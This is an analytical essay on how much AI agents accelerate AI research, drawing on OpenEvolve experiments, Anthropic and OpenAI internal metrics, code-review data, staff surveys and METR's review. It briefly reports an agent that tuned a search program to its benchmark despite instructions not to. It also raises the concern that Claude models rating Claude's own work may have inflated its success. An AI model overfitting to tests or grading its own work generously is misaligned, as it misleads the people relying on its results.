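Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, use AI to improve the small algorithms that determine how well a large system runs. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to 11 problems in scheduling, networking, databases and AI systems. Each search took 40 minutes to 12 hours and cost no more than $20. People also needed a few hours to a few days to define each problem and its evaluator.

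One of these problems concerned mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Chips that hold heavily used experts get too much work, so a program regularly copies these experts and moves them between chips. An openly available version of this program took 540 milliseconds to compute a new arrangement, and an unpublished version from an AI lab took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve found a version that took 3.7 milliseconds, about five times faster than the lab's.

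The new algorithm did not produce better arrangements. With all three versions, the average chip had about two-thirds as much work as the busiest one. If every chip has to wait for the busiest, about a third of the chips' capacity goes unused. Saving 16 milliseconds matters only if the program runs very often. If it runs once a minute, the saving is 0.03% of the time.

Another problem was how to run jobs cheaply on cloud computers that the provider can take back at any moment. OpenEvolve's policy saved 7% more on average than the best published one, partly by ignoring machines that seemed likely to be taken back soon. For databases, Cheng and colleagues looked for an order of transactions that causes few conflicts. Under realistic conditions, OpenEvolve only reproduced the best published algorithm, which the model had probably seen in training. It found a better algorithm for a version of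 the problem with no published solution, in which a whole batch of transactions can be rearranged in advance.

These results came from single projects by different students. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a more systematic sequel, tested three search programs on ten problems and ran every search three times. The best solution for the load-balancing problem was now 13 times as fast as the lab's. But on the cloud-computer problem, OpenEvolve's average result with each of the two models used was worse than the published policy it had beaten before. It had 100 attempts per search instead of 400. None of the programs improved on the published method for moving data between cloud providers.

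*ScientistOne* (2026), which reuses five of the problems to test research agents, runs each evaluator five times because scores vary from run to run. Small gains from a single search could therefore be due to chance.

The first Berkeley paper includes a survey of 31 doctoral students in computer systems, who spent about 42% of their research time designing and evaluating algorithms. By Amdahl's law, doing this part instantly would make their research at most 1.7 times as fast. The method does not speed up the rest of their work, which was choosing problems, building the means to evaluate solutions, and writing papers.

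The researchers mostly tested algorithms in simulators because running a real system takes far longer. The simulator for the mixture-of-experts problem had only 168 lines of code. Cheng and colleagues warn that an accurate simulator for a complex system such as a database is much harder to build. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (2026) tries to remove this obstacle by automating the evaluation as well.

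### Repairing systems that are already running

When a system is in daily use, engineers can test a fix by seeing whether the fault goes away. Claude found the cause of Anthropic's crashing training jobs in about two hours, partly because it could check after each change whether the jobs still crashed.

Anthropic does not say whether engineers could simply have undone the upgrade that caused the crashes, so it is unclear how much research time Claude saved. If they could have, Claude saved one person a few days of work; otherwise, it also saved days of computing on tens of thousands of jobs.

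The company counts this among its most open-ended tasks. Claude succeeded at 76% of these tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and it may have counted too many as successes.

The more than 800 fixes to one class of errors also had a clear measure of success, since Anthropic could count how often the errors occurred, and they fell by a factor of a thousand. The engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years, which is about ten hours per fix at 2,000 working hours a year. That is plausible for someone repairing unfamiliar code, but nobody tested it.

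Finding bugs before they cause trouble is harder. Anthropic had Claude review past changes to its code and found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so catching even a third would have been an improvement.

### How much depends on existing tests

The fastest builds were those in which agents could check their work against something that already existed.

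| System | Code | Time | Cost | What agents checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun in Rust | 535,496 lines translated | 11 days | $165,000 | Bun's own tests |
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | just under $20,000 | standard test suites and GCC |
| pgrust | 250,000 lines in the first 2 weeks | about 3 months to pass all tests | $1,600 a month in spring | PostgreSQL's regression tests |
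| VibeTensor | about 200,000 lines | about 2 months | not published | PyTorch for selected operations; agents' own tests |

The table alone cannot show that the tests caused the differences in results. The projects used different models and budgets, and translating a line of code is easier than writing a new one. People also tend to choose projects that have good tests. According to Willison (2026), when the developers of the Ladybird web browser wanted to use agents to help move part of it to Rust, they started with components that a large public test suite already covered. Projects without tests may be missing from the record because nobody tried them, or because nobody could tell whether they had succeeded.

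Carlini's compiler is better evidence because the model and the project stayed the same. Sixteen agents made no progress on compiling the Linux kernel until he gave them a way to compare parts of their work with GCC's. After that, they could all contribute.

Agents can write their own tests, but then the same misunderstanding can affect both the program and its tests. In *building sqlite with a small swarm*, three agents wrote a small database of about 19,000 lines that passed all 282 of their own tests. The developer running the agents was certain that it would fail the official tests of SQLite, the database it imitated, and did not run them. A reader found that joining NULL, which marks a missing value in SQL, to the word "hello" produced "NULLhello" when the result should have been NULL.

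An existing test is not enough if it covers too little. *The benchmarkpocalypse* describes an agent that worked for a month on a text-search program. The program was 1.4 times as fast as a well-regarded existing one on the benchmark the agent used throughout, but ten times slower on some cases from a different benchmark, even though the agent had been told not to tailor its code to the tests.

Tests can show agents that they have failed, but the model still has to be able to find a solution. The speed of compiled code is easy to measure, and Carlini assigned one agent specifically to make the compiler's output efficient, but that output remained slower than GCC's unoptimised code. The 32-kilobyte limit was equally clear, and the agents could not meet it.

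### Testing a new training framework

Agents could check much of a new training framework with little compute. They can compare each operation's output with PyTorch's, and train a small model on one chip and on four to see whether the results agree. They can also switch off a chip in a small cluster to check that training resumes properly.

Other faults appear only at full scale, where tests are expensive. Suppose a lab rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each. An hour-long test would cost $20,000, about as much as the whole C compiler. Bun's agents went through 135 builds that ran tests before finishing the port. The same number of hour-long tests on the cluster would cost $2.7 million and take the chips away from research for more than five days.

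A lab that rewrites its existing framework can check the new version more easily, because it can train the same model with both versions and compare the results. As with kernels, the results will not match exactly, and engineers can miss a small fault if its effect falls within the difference they decide to accept. The lab has much less to compare with if it needs a new framework because the old one cannot handle a new chip or model design.

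Ordinary training runs also test the framework, with no extra compute. Anthropic's crashing jobs show that an agent can make good use of a failure on a large cluster. This works best for faults that stop the program. If corrections from one chip in a thousand go missing, every job keeps running, and an agent has nothing to investigate until somebody suspects a problem.

As with new pretraining methods, faster coding could leave a lab with more candidate frameworks than it can afford to test at full scale. Agents could reduce the cost of testing by building better simulators, which are ordinary software, and the lab could check the simulators' predictions against records of past training runs. The internal tools that researchers use every day don't need such expensive tests. For example, a lab can test a tool that compares training runs on just a few old runs.

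## Company records of code written and software released

The builds described so far were single projects that somebody chose to write about. Company records also include failures and dull work, and they can cover hundreds of people over several years. Researchers can use them to follow code from the programmer to the user by counting lines written, changes merged, versions released and downloads. These counts tend to increase less at the later stages.

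### Lines of code

AI companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes. Google has reported that AI writes 25%, later 50% and most recently 75% of its new code. These figures don't show whether AI has added to the code programmers write by hand or replaced some of it. If Google's programmers wrote the same amount by hand throughout, its total output of new code tripled. If total output stayed the same, they now write a third as much by hand as they did at the start.

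Anthropic defines its share more exactly, as the percentage of lines merged into its production code that it can attribute to Claude. This was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and above 80% in May 2026. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. The lower figure also excludes scripts that researchers write for one experiment and never merge, which may matter more for the pace of research.

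By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. This timing makes AI the obvious cause. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write.

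The two figures are hard to reconcile if taken literally. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. If Claude wrote 80% of those, the engineer would still have written 160, more than their entire output in 2024. People who spend their days directing Claude and reviewing its work are unlikely to type more than they used to. More probably, Claude's real share is well above 80%, or much of the rest is automatically generated.

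Lines of code are also a poor measure of what a program does. An agent that copies a block of code into five places, instead of writing one function that all five can use, produces more lines and a program that is harder to maintain. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Many but not all of its staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good.

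Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gave a much lower figure. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic said this within a few months of reporting an eightfold increase in code, though the code figure is a comparison with 2024 and the research figure is a comparison with a present-day Anthropic that has no AI tools.

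### Changes merged at a company with a target

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, sets of changes that a colleague can review and accept as a whole. A pull request is a somewhat better unit of output than a line of code, because someone has to decide it is worth merging.

In June 2025, a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software set its developers a public goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. It placed no limit on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

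The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers submitted 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2 a month. These figures include both merged and unmerged pull requests and exclude developers who submitted none that month. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Some of this increase might have happened without AI. To estimate the tools' effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a 30% increase, while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, a 10% increase. The method would attribute a gain of about 18% to AI (1.3/1.1).

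On this basis, developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they first started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more.

| What is compared | Increase |
|---|---|
| All pull requests at the company, April 2026 and early 2025 | 3.1 times |
| Merged pull requests per engineer | 2.31 times |
| Submitted pull requests per active developer | 2.09 times |
| Estimated effect of AI at April 2026 levels of use | 1.46 times |
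| Estimated effect when a developer first uses AI | about 1.12 times |

He and colleagues treat 1.46 as their main estimate. It could be too high, because nobody assigned the tools at random, and a developer who has a productive month for other reasons will also use AI more that month. Two other statistical methods give average gains since adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. But these estimates could also be too low. AI use rose steeply across the whole company in early 2026, and methods of this kind tend not to attribute a gain to AI when everyone makes it in the same month.

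Developers apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer working days and weeks also explain little of the gain, with extra days accounting for at most a fifth of it. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or faults in the new code.

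When developers started using AI, their output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down, also took place in large, mature projects. But the company's newer repositories used more modern technology, so their age may not be the reason for the larger increase.

He and colleagues could not attribute the rise in the developers' output to better models alone. They estimated the jump in output after each of three model releases, but found an equally large jump when they used August 2025 as a made-up release date. AI use was growing around all of these dates, so they could not separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use.

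He and his colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for the industry because the company was unusually keen on AI, but AI labs are even keener. In April 2026 the company's developers used $856 worth of Claude Code a month on average, or about $19 per pull request. By August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day.

### Code review as a bottleneck

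At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to read.

A typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, the same as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

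Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Work piled up at review, which had not become faster, as Amdahl's law would predict.

Review is a less rigid bottleneck than computing power, because a company can decide to do less of it. This company did so without obvious harm. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they did not submit more bug fixes than new features in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. But He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and such problems may take years to appear.

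Some AI software developed in public also gets very little review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in 2,135 public repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By the end of the period studied, at least 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI use. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with them. This gap disappeared after adjustment for who contributed the changes, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among people operating fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. However, it was only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before there were any detectable signs of AI use, so agents do not fully explain the low rate.

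In another open-source sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors with no ownership of the code they were changing. These contributors got approval faster and with less scrutiny than the projects' core members did, whereas the reverse was true for code that people wrote alone.

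Anthropic has also found that its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company now has another copy of Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged.

Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That is encouraging, but engineers wrote that code, and Claude writes most of the code that the reviewer now reads. A model may overlook the same mistakes when it reviews code as when it writes it, so it might catch a smaller share of the bugs in its own work. The estimate also leaves out false alarms, which engineers have to spend time dismissing.

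How much a lab can gain by reviewing less depends on the code. Nobody needs to read every line of a dashboard that shows training results, since its owner will notice if it breaks. But if a change to the training framework makes it ignore the corrections from one chip, the model still trains, and the lab may waste weeks of computing before anyone notices. Careful review of the training framework is worth the time, and AI research depends on this code most.

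### Releases and downloads

Users get nothing from merged code until the company releases it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release.

Each release might contain more. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year if it writes three times as much code, but its users may get three times as many improvements. The 180% is also the highest increase, so it may not describe the same programmers as the 30%. But part of the gap probably comes from work that agents have not sped up much, such as deciding what a program should do, testing it with users and fixing what they complain about.

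Downloads can also understate the value of new software. People have only so much time to try new programs, so ten competing note-taking apps may share the users that three apps had before. A better version of an existing program may save its current users a lot of time without attracting new ones. The flat downloads are therefore good evidence that more code does not automatically bring more users, but weak evidence that the extra code has no value.

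Downloads matter even less for AI labs, because their own researchers are the main users of their training frameworks and internal tools, and they aim to build a better model. The labs' records of research tasks and experiments are a closer measure of progress toward that goal than any count of code.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The figure that Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, ranging from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely by itself. Epoch AI has also listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5.

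Suppose a researcher notices that a new model has become worse at arithmetic. At AL3 ("collaborates"), she decides which earlier versions to compare and which test to run next, and Claude does large parts of the work under her close direction. At AL4 ("leads"), she asks Claude to find out why the model got worse and supervises while it does most of the work. At AL5, Claude would notice the problem itself, then develop, test and deploy a solution without her.

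The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Mint reported that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. That leaves about 64% or more at AL3, where people still direct Claude closely.

An index with thresholds can rise suddenly even when the underlying change is gradual. Suppose Claude could do 45% of a typical task from a single prompt in February and 55% in August. If "most" means more than half, that task moves from AL3 to AL4, although the researcher's share of the work has fallen only from 55% to 45%. If many tasks were just below the threshold, a modest improvement could move all of them at once.

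The share also depends on what counts as work. If Claude leads a hundred small investigations that nobody would otherwise have carried out, its share of the research rises even though the researchers do as much as before. Claude models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records, so they may have rated Claude too generously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic itself mentions the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. A constant bias in Claude's favor would make the 26% too high but could not by itself explain the rise from under 1%.

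Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor figures like these. The public may still learn only part of what they find. When METR assessed the company's research in October 2026, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

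Agents also needed help with shorter tasks. Of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required at least one human intervention. The time saved depends on how long the person spends supervising. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task still saves nearly all six hours, but she saves much less if she has to watch it for three hours to know when to step in.

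By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It also counts running time rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails adds a full day to the agent total.

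OpenAI used an AI agent as a classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The company reports that success rates generally increased between January and July 2026 for tasks of several lengths. However, the writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat and considers them evidence that better AI is doing little to speed up AI research. He estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. A very rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues put the necessary increase at less than a factor of two.

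The task chart cannot settle this disagreement, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, so success rates can stay flat despite the improvement. Researchers may also learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at, which would raise success rates even if the agents stayed the same. OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many open-ended tasks, where agents tend to do worst.

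Other OpenAI records give better clues about engineering as a bottleneck. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its office hours and now spends the time improving its systems. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI does not believe people were asking elsewhere. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay, but these records do not show how many days researchers used to lose to it.

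OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents probably contributed, but the company's computing power also grew a lot over that period, so the increase does not show whether engineering work or limited computing power had been holding researchers back.

An interruption in August offers a little more evidence. OpenAI restricted its unreleased Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the chips, which offset about 85% of the decline.

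If working code had been the main shortage, many of those chips would probably have sat idle while people prepared something else to run. Researchers apparently had other experiments ready, or could get agents to prepare them within days, which suggests they were short of chips. This evidence is weak, because a lab will always try to use such expensive hardware, and the replacement experiments may have been much less valuable than the originals.

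## Interviews, surveys and budgets on what limits AI labs

OpenAI's experience with Astra suggested that chips were scarcer than working code. In interviews, lab researchers have mostly agreed, saying that compute limits large experiments, but they name coding time as the limit on small ones. They generally have more ideas than they can test and cannot tell in advance which are good.

Coding agents have since removed much of the delay on small experiments. By late 2026, staff at Anthropic were short of time to read what agents had produced and decide what to do next. Labs therefore probably no longer have a general shortage of engineers, though they may still lack the few specialists who can run very large training systems.

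### What researchers say holds them up

In 2024, Owen published interviews with AI researchers for Epoch AI, mainly about which tasks make up their work and when AI might automate them. The interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) dealt more directly with what limits a lab. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would multiply its labour by 900. The company would have enough chips to run the copies, and its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

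Most of the researchers thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said tasks were already waiting for chips, so abundant labour would not bring an enormous speedup. Another could list many places to look for improvements, such as the training data and the model's design, but would need compute to test any of them.

The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed their uncertainty. In the economists' production function with equal weights, multiplying labour by 900 doubles research effort if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and multiplies it by 20 if the elasticity is about 0.93. The interviews therefore hardly narrow the range that economists dispute.

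For small experiments, by contrast, writing the code usually took longer than running it, so the researchers expected faster coding to let them test many more ideas. One added that fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model to a particular use, needs so little compute that a shortage of talent limits it more than a shortage of chips. But a result from a small model may not carry over to a large one. Training on human ratings, for example, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2.

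The five disagreed about how much labs would gain from better judgment in choosing experiments. One thought that many people already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a lab that chose more of them would gain a lot. A third described experiments that answer misguided questions as a kind of bug, and expected large savings from avoiding them.

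Forethought found these researchers through its own contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fairly quick progress. The researchers were describing how labs worked before coding agents, so their answers are more useful for identifying what limited research in 2024 than for judging how much today's agents help.

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop with a wider range of people, including lab staff, officials, academics and forecasters. It was a closed discussion lasting a day and a half, not a survey with a common question. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Toner and colleagues think lab staff have an advantage over other programmers because they know which tasks suit their own models and develop those models partly with AI research in mind.

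METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its evidence included about 15 interviews with key staff, according to the newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that coding an idea used to take a day or two, long enough that people left some experiments undone, and that with AI they were trying far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress.

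Both answers suggest that Anthropic had been short of labour, since neither faster coding nor more colleagues would have helped much if chips had been the only limit. However, the answers come from only two of about 15 people, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics.

In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

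### Why labs do not simply hire more engineers

People who doubt that engineering limits AI research often argue that a lab short of engineers would hire more until it had enough.

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $5 billion on research compute. Doubling the staff would cost another $1 billion, a sixth of the budget. If labour were the only bottleneck, this would double the lab's research. A lab that chooses not to do this presumably expects to gain much less from the extra staff, or to gain more by spending the money on chips.

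This argument has the advantage of relying on how labs spend their money instead of what their employees say. But it assumes that a lab can hire people who are as good as its current staff, accept the same pay and are useful immediately.

New employees need time to learn the code, and experienced colleagues have to teach them. If a team of 20 hires 20 more people and each takes up a quarter of one colleague's time, the team does the work of 15 people until the newcomers start contributing. A lab can therefore be short of people even when it is hiring as fast as it can train them.

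Anthropic may have been close to this position. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. At a steady rate, headcount would have doubled about every nine months, so at any time at least half of the staff would have joined in the previous nine months. The researcher who credited hiring with the company's faster progress may have been describing what happened once many newcomers had settled in.

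Larger teams are also harder to coordinate. Doubling a team from 20 people to 40 more than quadruples the number of pairs who could talk to each other, from 190 to 780. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought human companies lose a lot to poor communication, with executives slowing the flow of information and some teams doing work of doubtful value.

If coordination is the problem, however, another engineer would add little, and the lab instead needs ways to get more work done without adding people. Coding agents could help, since one person can direct several agents without explaining the project to several colleagues.

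A lab also has reason to limit hiring to protect its secrets. Any engineer who sees the training code could take what they learn to a competitor, and Anthropic guards such knowledge closely enough that it redacted much of METR's report. But Anthropic has kept hiring quickly, so secrecy is more likely to restrict who works on the most sensitive code than to stop hiring.

The most persuasive reply is that specialists are scarce. A good programmer who has never worked on a large training run can write a tool for comparing experiments, but may not know why a run on ten thousand chips has slowed by 3%, or whether a sudden jump in the model's errors will correct itself. People learn this mostly by working on large runs, which few companies have. Higher pay can move specialists between labs, but it cannot quickly produce new ones, so a lab could turn away hundreds of capable engineers and still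 have nobody free to repair its training framework.

Anthropic's recent hiring is consistent with a falling need for ordinary programming. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires. About a third of its machine learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Even so, the number of technical employees kept growing.

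The same records give less support to the idea that specialists are the main shortage. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgment relative to both implementation and field-specific technical expertise. If specialist knowledge were the main shortage, managers might be expected to emphasise it more. But the finding covers hiring managers in general, and a shortage of twenty people who can run the largest training systems would hardly affect it.

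### Spending on people and agents

A lab can now add programming labour by using chips to run coding agents. This avoids months of training new employees and some of the coordination that larger teams need.

Anthropic told investors that its internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly personnel expenses in April 2026. Rai reports that the value of this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, or about one doubling a month. If growth was steady, the value was about 30 times as high in September as in April, and staff costs cannot have grown nearly as fast.

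This comparison exaggerates what the agents cost relative to staff. Anthropic probably spends well below the price it charges to run Claude, and its figure for personnel leaves out company stock, which can be a large part of an AI researcher's pay. That personnel figure also covers the whole company, including sales and legal staff. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day in August, which would come to over $150,000 in a year of 250 working days.

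Even at a lower cost, agents use chips that could serve customers or run experiments. Over six months, OpenAI increased coding agents' share of its research compute a hundredfold. This would have made little sense if labour had been plentiful and chips scarce. Including agents therefore changes the conclusion of the hiring argument, because labs added a great deal of labour once they could get it quickly.

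A hundredfold increase in the compute used by agents does not show that labour was scarcer than compute. It could take agents from 0.1% of research compute to 10%, leaving 90% for experiments and training. Agents have also become much better, and companies buy more of something when its quality rises, even if they were not short of it before. Labs are presumably trying to balance agents against experiments, and would stop giving agents more chips once another experiment seemed more valuable than another agent.

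Anthropic told investors that the compute it devotes to internal use makes its development continuously faster. As a company about to sell shares, it has good reason to describe its spending that way. The spending shows that Anthropic expects agents to be worth the chips they run on, but not how much faster its models improve as a result.

### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic has asked its employees several times how much Claude helps them. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of them and interviewed 53. They estimated that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. METR's trials left out such work, which may have included both useful experiments and unnecessary dashboards.

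In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. The company thought this was probably too high. By October, the average estimate in informal polls was about 12 times for its most capable internal model, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

| Date | Respondents | Estimate |
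|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic employees | 27% of AI-assisted work would not otherwise have been done |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers, in METR's survey | median of 3 times the speed and 1.4 to 2 times the value |
| March 2026 | 130 people at Anthropic | median of about 4 times the output |
| A few months before October 2026 | Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 | average of about 6 times |
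| October 2026 | Anthropic staff using the best internal model | average of about 12 times |

The Anthropic figures probably rose partly because the models improved, but the figures come from different groups answering different questions. The later figures are also averages instead of medians, and a few very high answers can raise an average a lot. If nine people answer 5 and one answers 75, the average is 12. An earlier Anthropic survey of heavy Claude users had a median of 2 and an average above 3, according to a post by the forum user wunan, who also suspected that the answers were inflated.

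When Anthropic published the fourfold figure, Redwood Research wanted to know exactly what the company had asked and how long people had spent answering. These details can change the answer. Suppose a researcher spends most of her week reading results, and Claude writes her a tool in one hour that would have taken her twelve. She could truthfully answer 12x if she is thinking of the tool, and perhaps 1.5x if she is thinking of how much less research she would finish without AI.

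Staff could draw few such distinctions in the October polls, where Brinsa reports that they voted by adding emoji reactions to Slack messages. According to Infobae, METR objected that people had put little effort into their answers and that faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. People may also misjudge their own speed, as developers did in METR's first trial.

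METR had criticised Anthropic's surveys before it saw the Slack polls. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that part of the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR knew from its own research how hard it is to get accurate estimates from such questions.

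Coarse answer options in surveys are a particular problem when AI gradually takes over parts of a job. People asked only whether a model can replace a researcher will answer no for a model that does 5% of the work and perhaps also for one that does 80%, even though the second could make research much faster. METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

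According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR the survey's questions and details of its follow-up with participants, which went beyond the published summary. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on evidence other than the survey, including its own tests of the model. It recommended that Anthropic survey more people, change the framing and offer finer answer options.

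In this case, Anthropic used its survey to argue that AI could do less than people feared. Poor surveys can therefore mislead in either direction, and the true gain may not always be far below what staff report.

Outside estimates have also had problems. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain at around the same time, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, a larger speedup than either had expected.

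### How a twelvefold gain can fit a doubled pace

METR considered the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. The table below shows how that is possible if everyone at a lab actually produces more by the stated factor. It uses the economists' production function with equal weights on labour and compute, and elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 1. It also uses Forethought's assumption that half of the improvement in models comes from better software and half from more training compute.

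| True gain in staff output | Research effort | Pace of model improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times | about 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 to 2 times | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| 12 times | 1.8 to 3.5 times | 1.4 to 2.2 times |

Even if the Slack polls were exactly right, models would improve only about twice as fast at the high end of this range. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's finding even if the staff did not exaggerate.

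A doubled pace is harder to explain if the staff did exaggerate. If their true gain was fourfold, the table gives a pace of at most 1.5 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered this subjective estimate very uncertain. With an overall pace of 1.9 times, AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7 times, which is above that maximum.

Several things could explain the gap. The staff may have been closer to the truth than their critics think. Agents may also have saved compute, which the table leaves out, for example by writing faster kernels or stopping bad runs early. Hiring may have contributed more than METR believed, as one of its interviewees thought. There may also be no gap, since METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3 times, which a fourfold gain could explain.

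The table also somewhat understates the gap. METR's baseline was Anthropic between March 2024 and October 2025, when its staff already had some help from AI, so the gain from AI since then must be smaller than the total gain. This makes a doubled pace harder to explain by labour alone.

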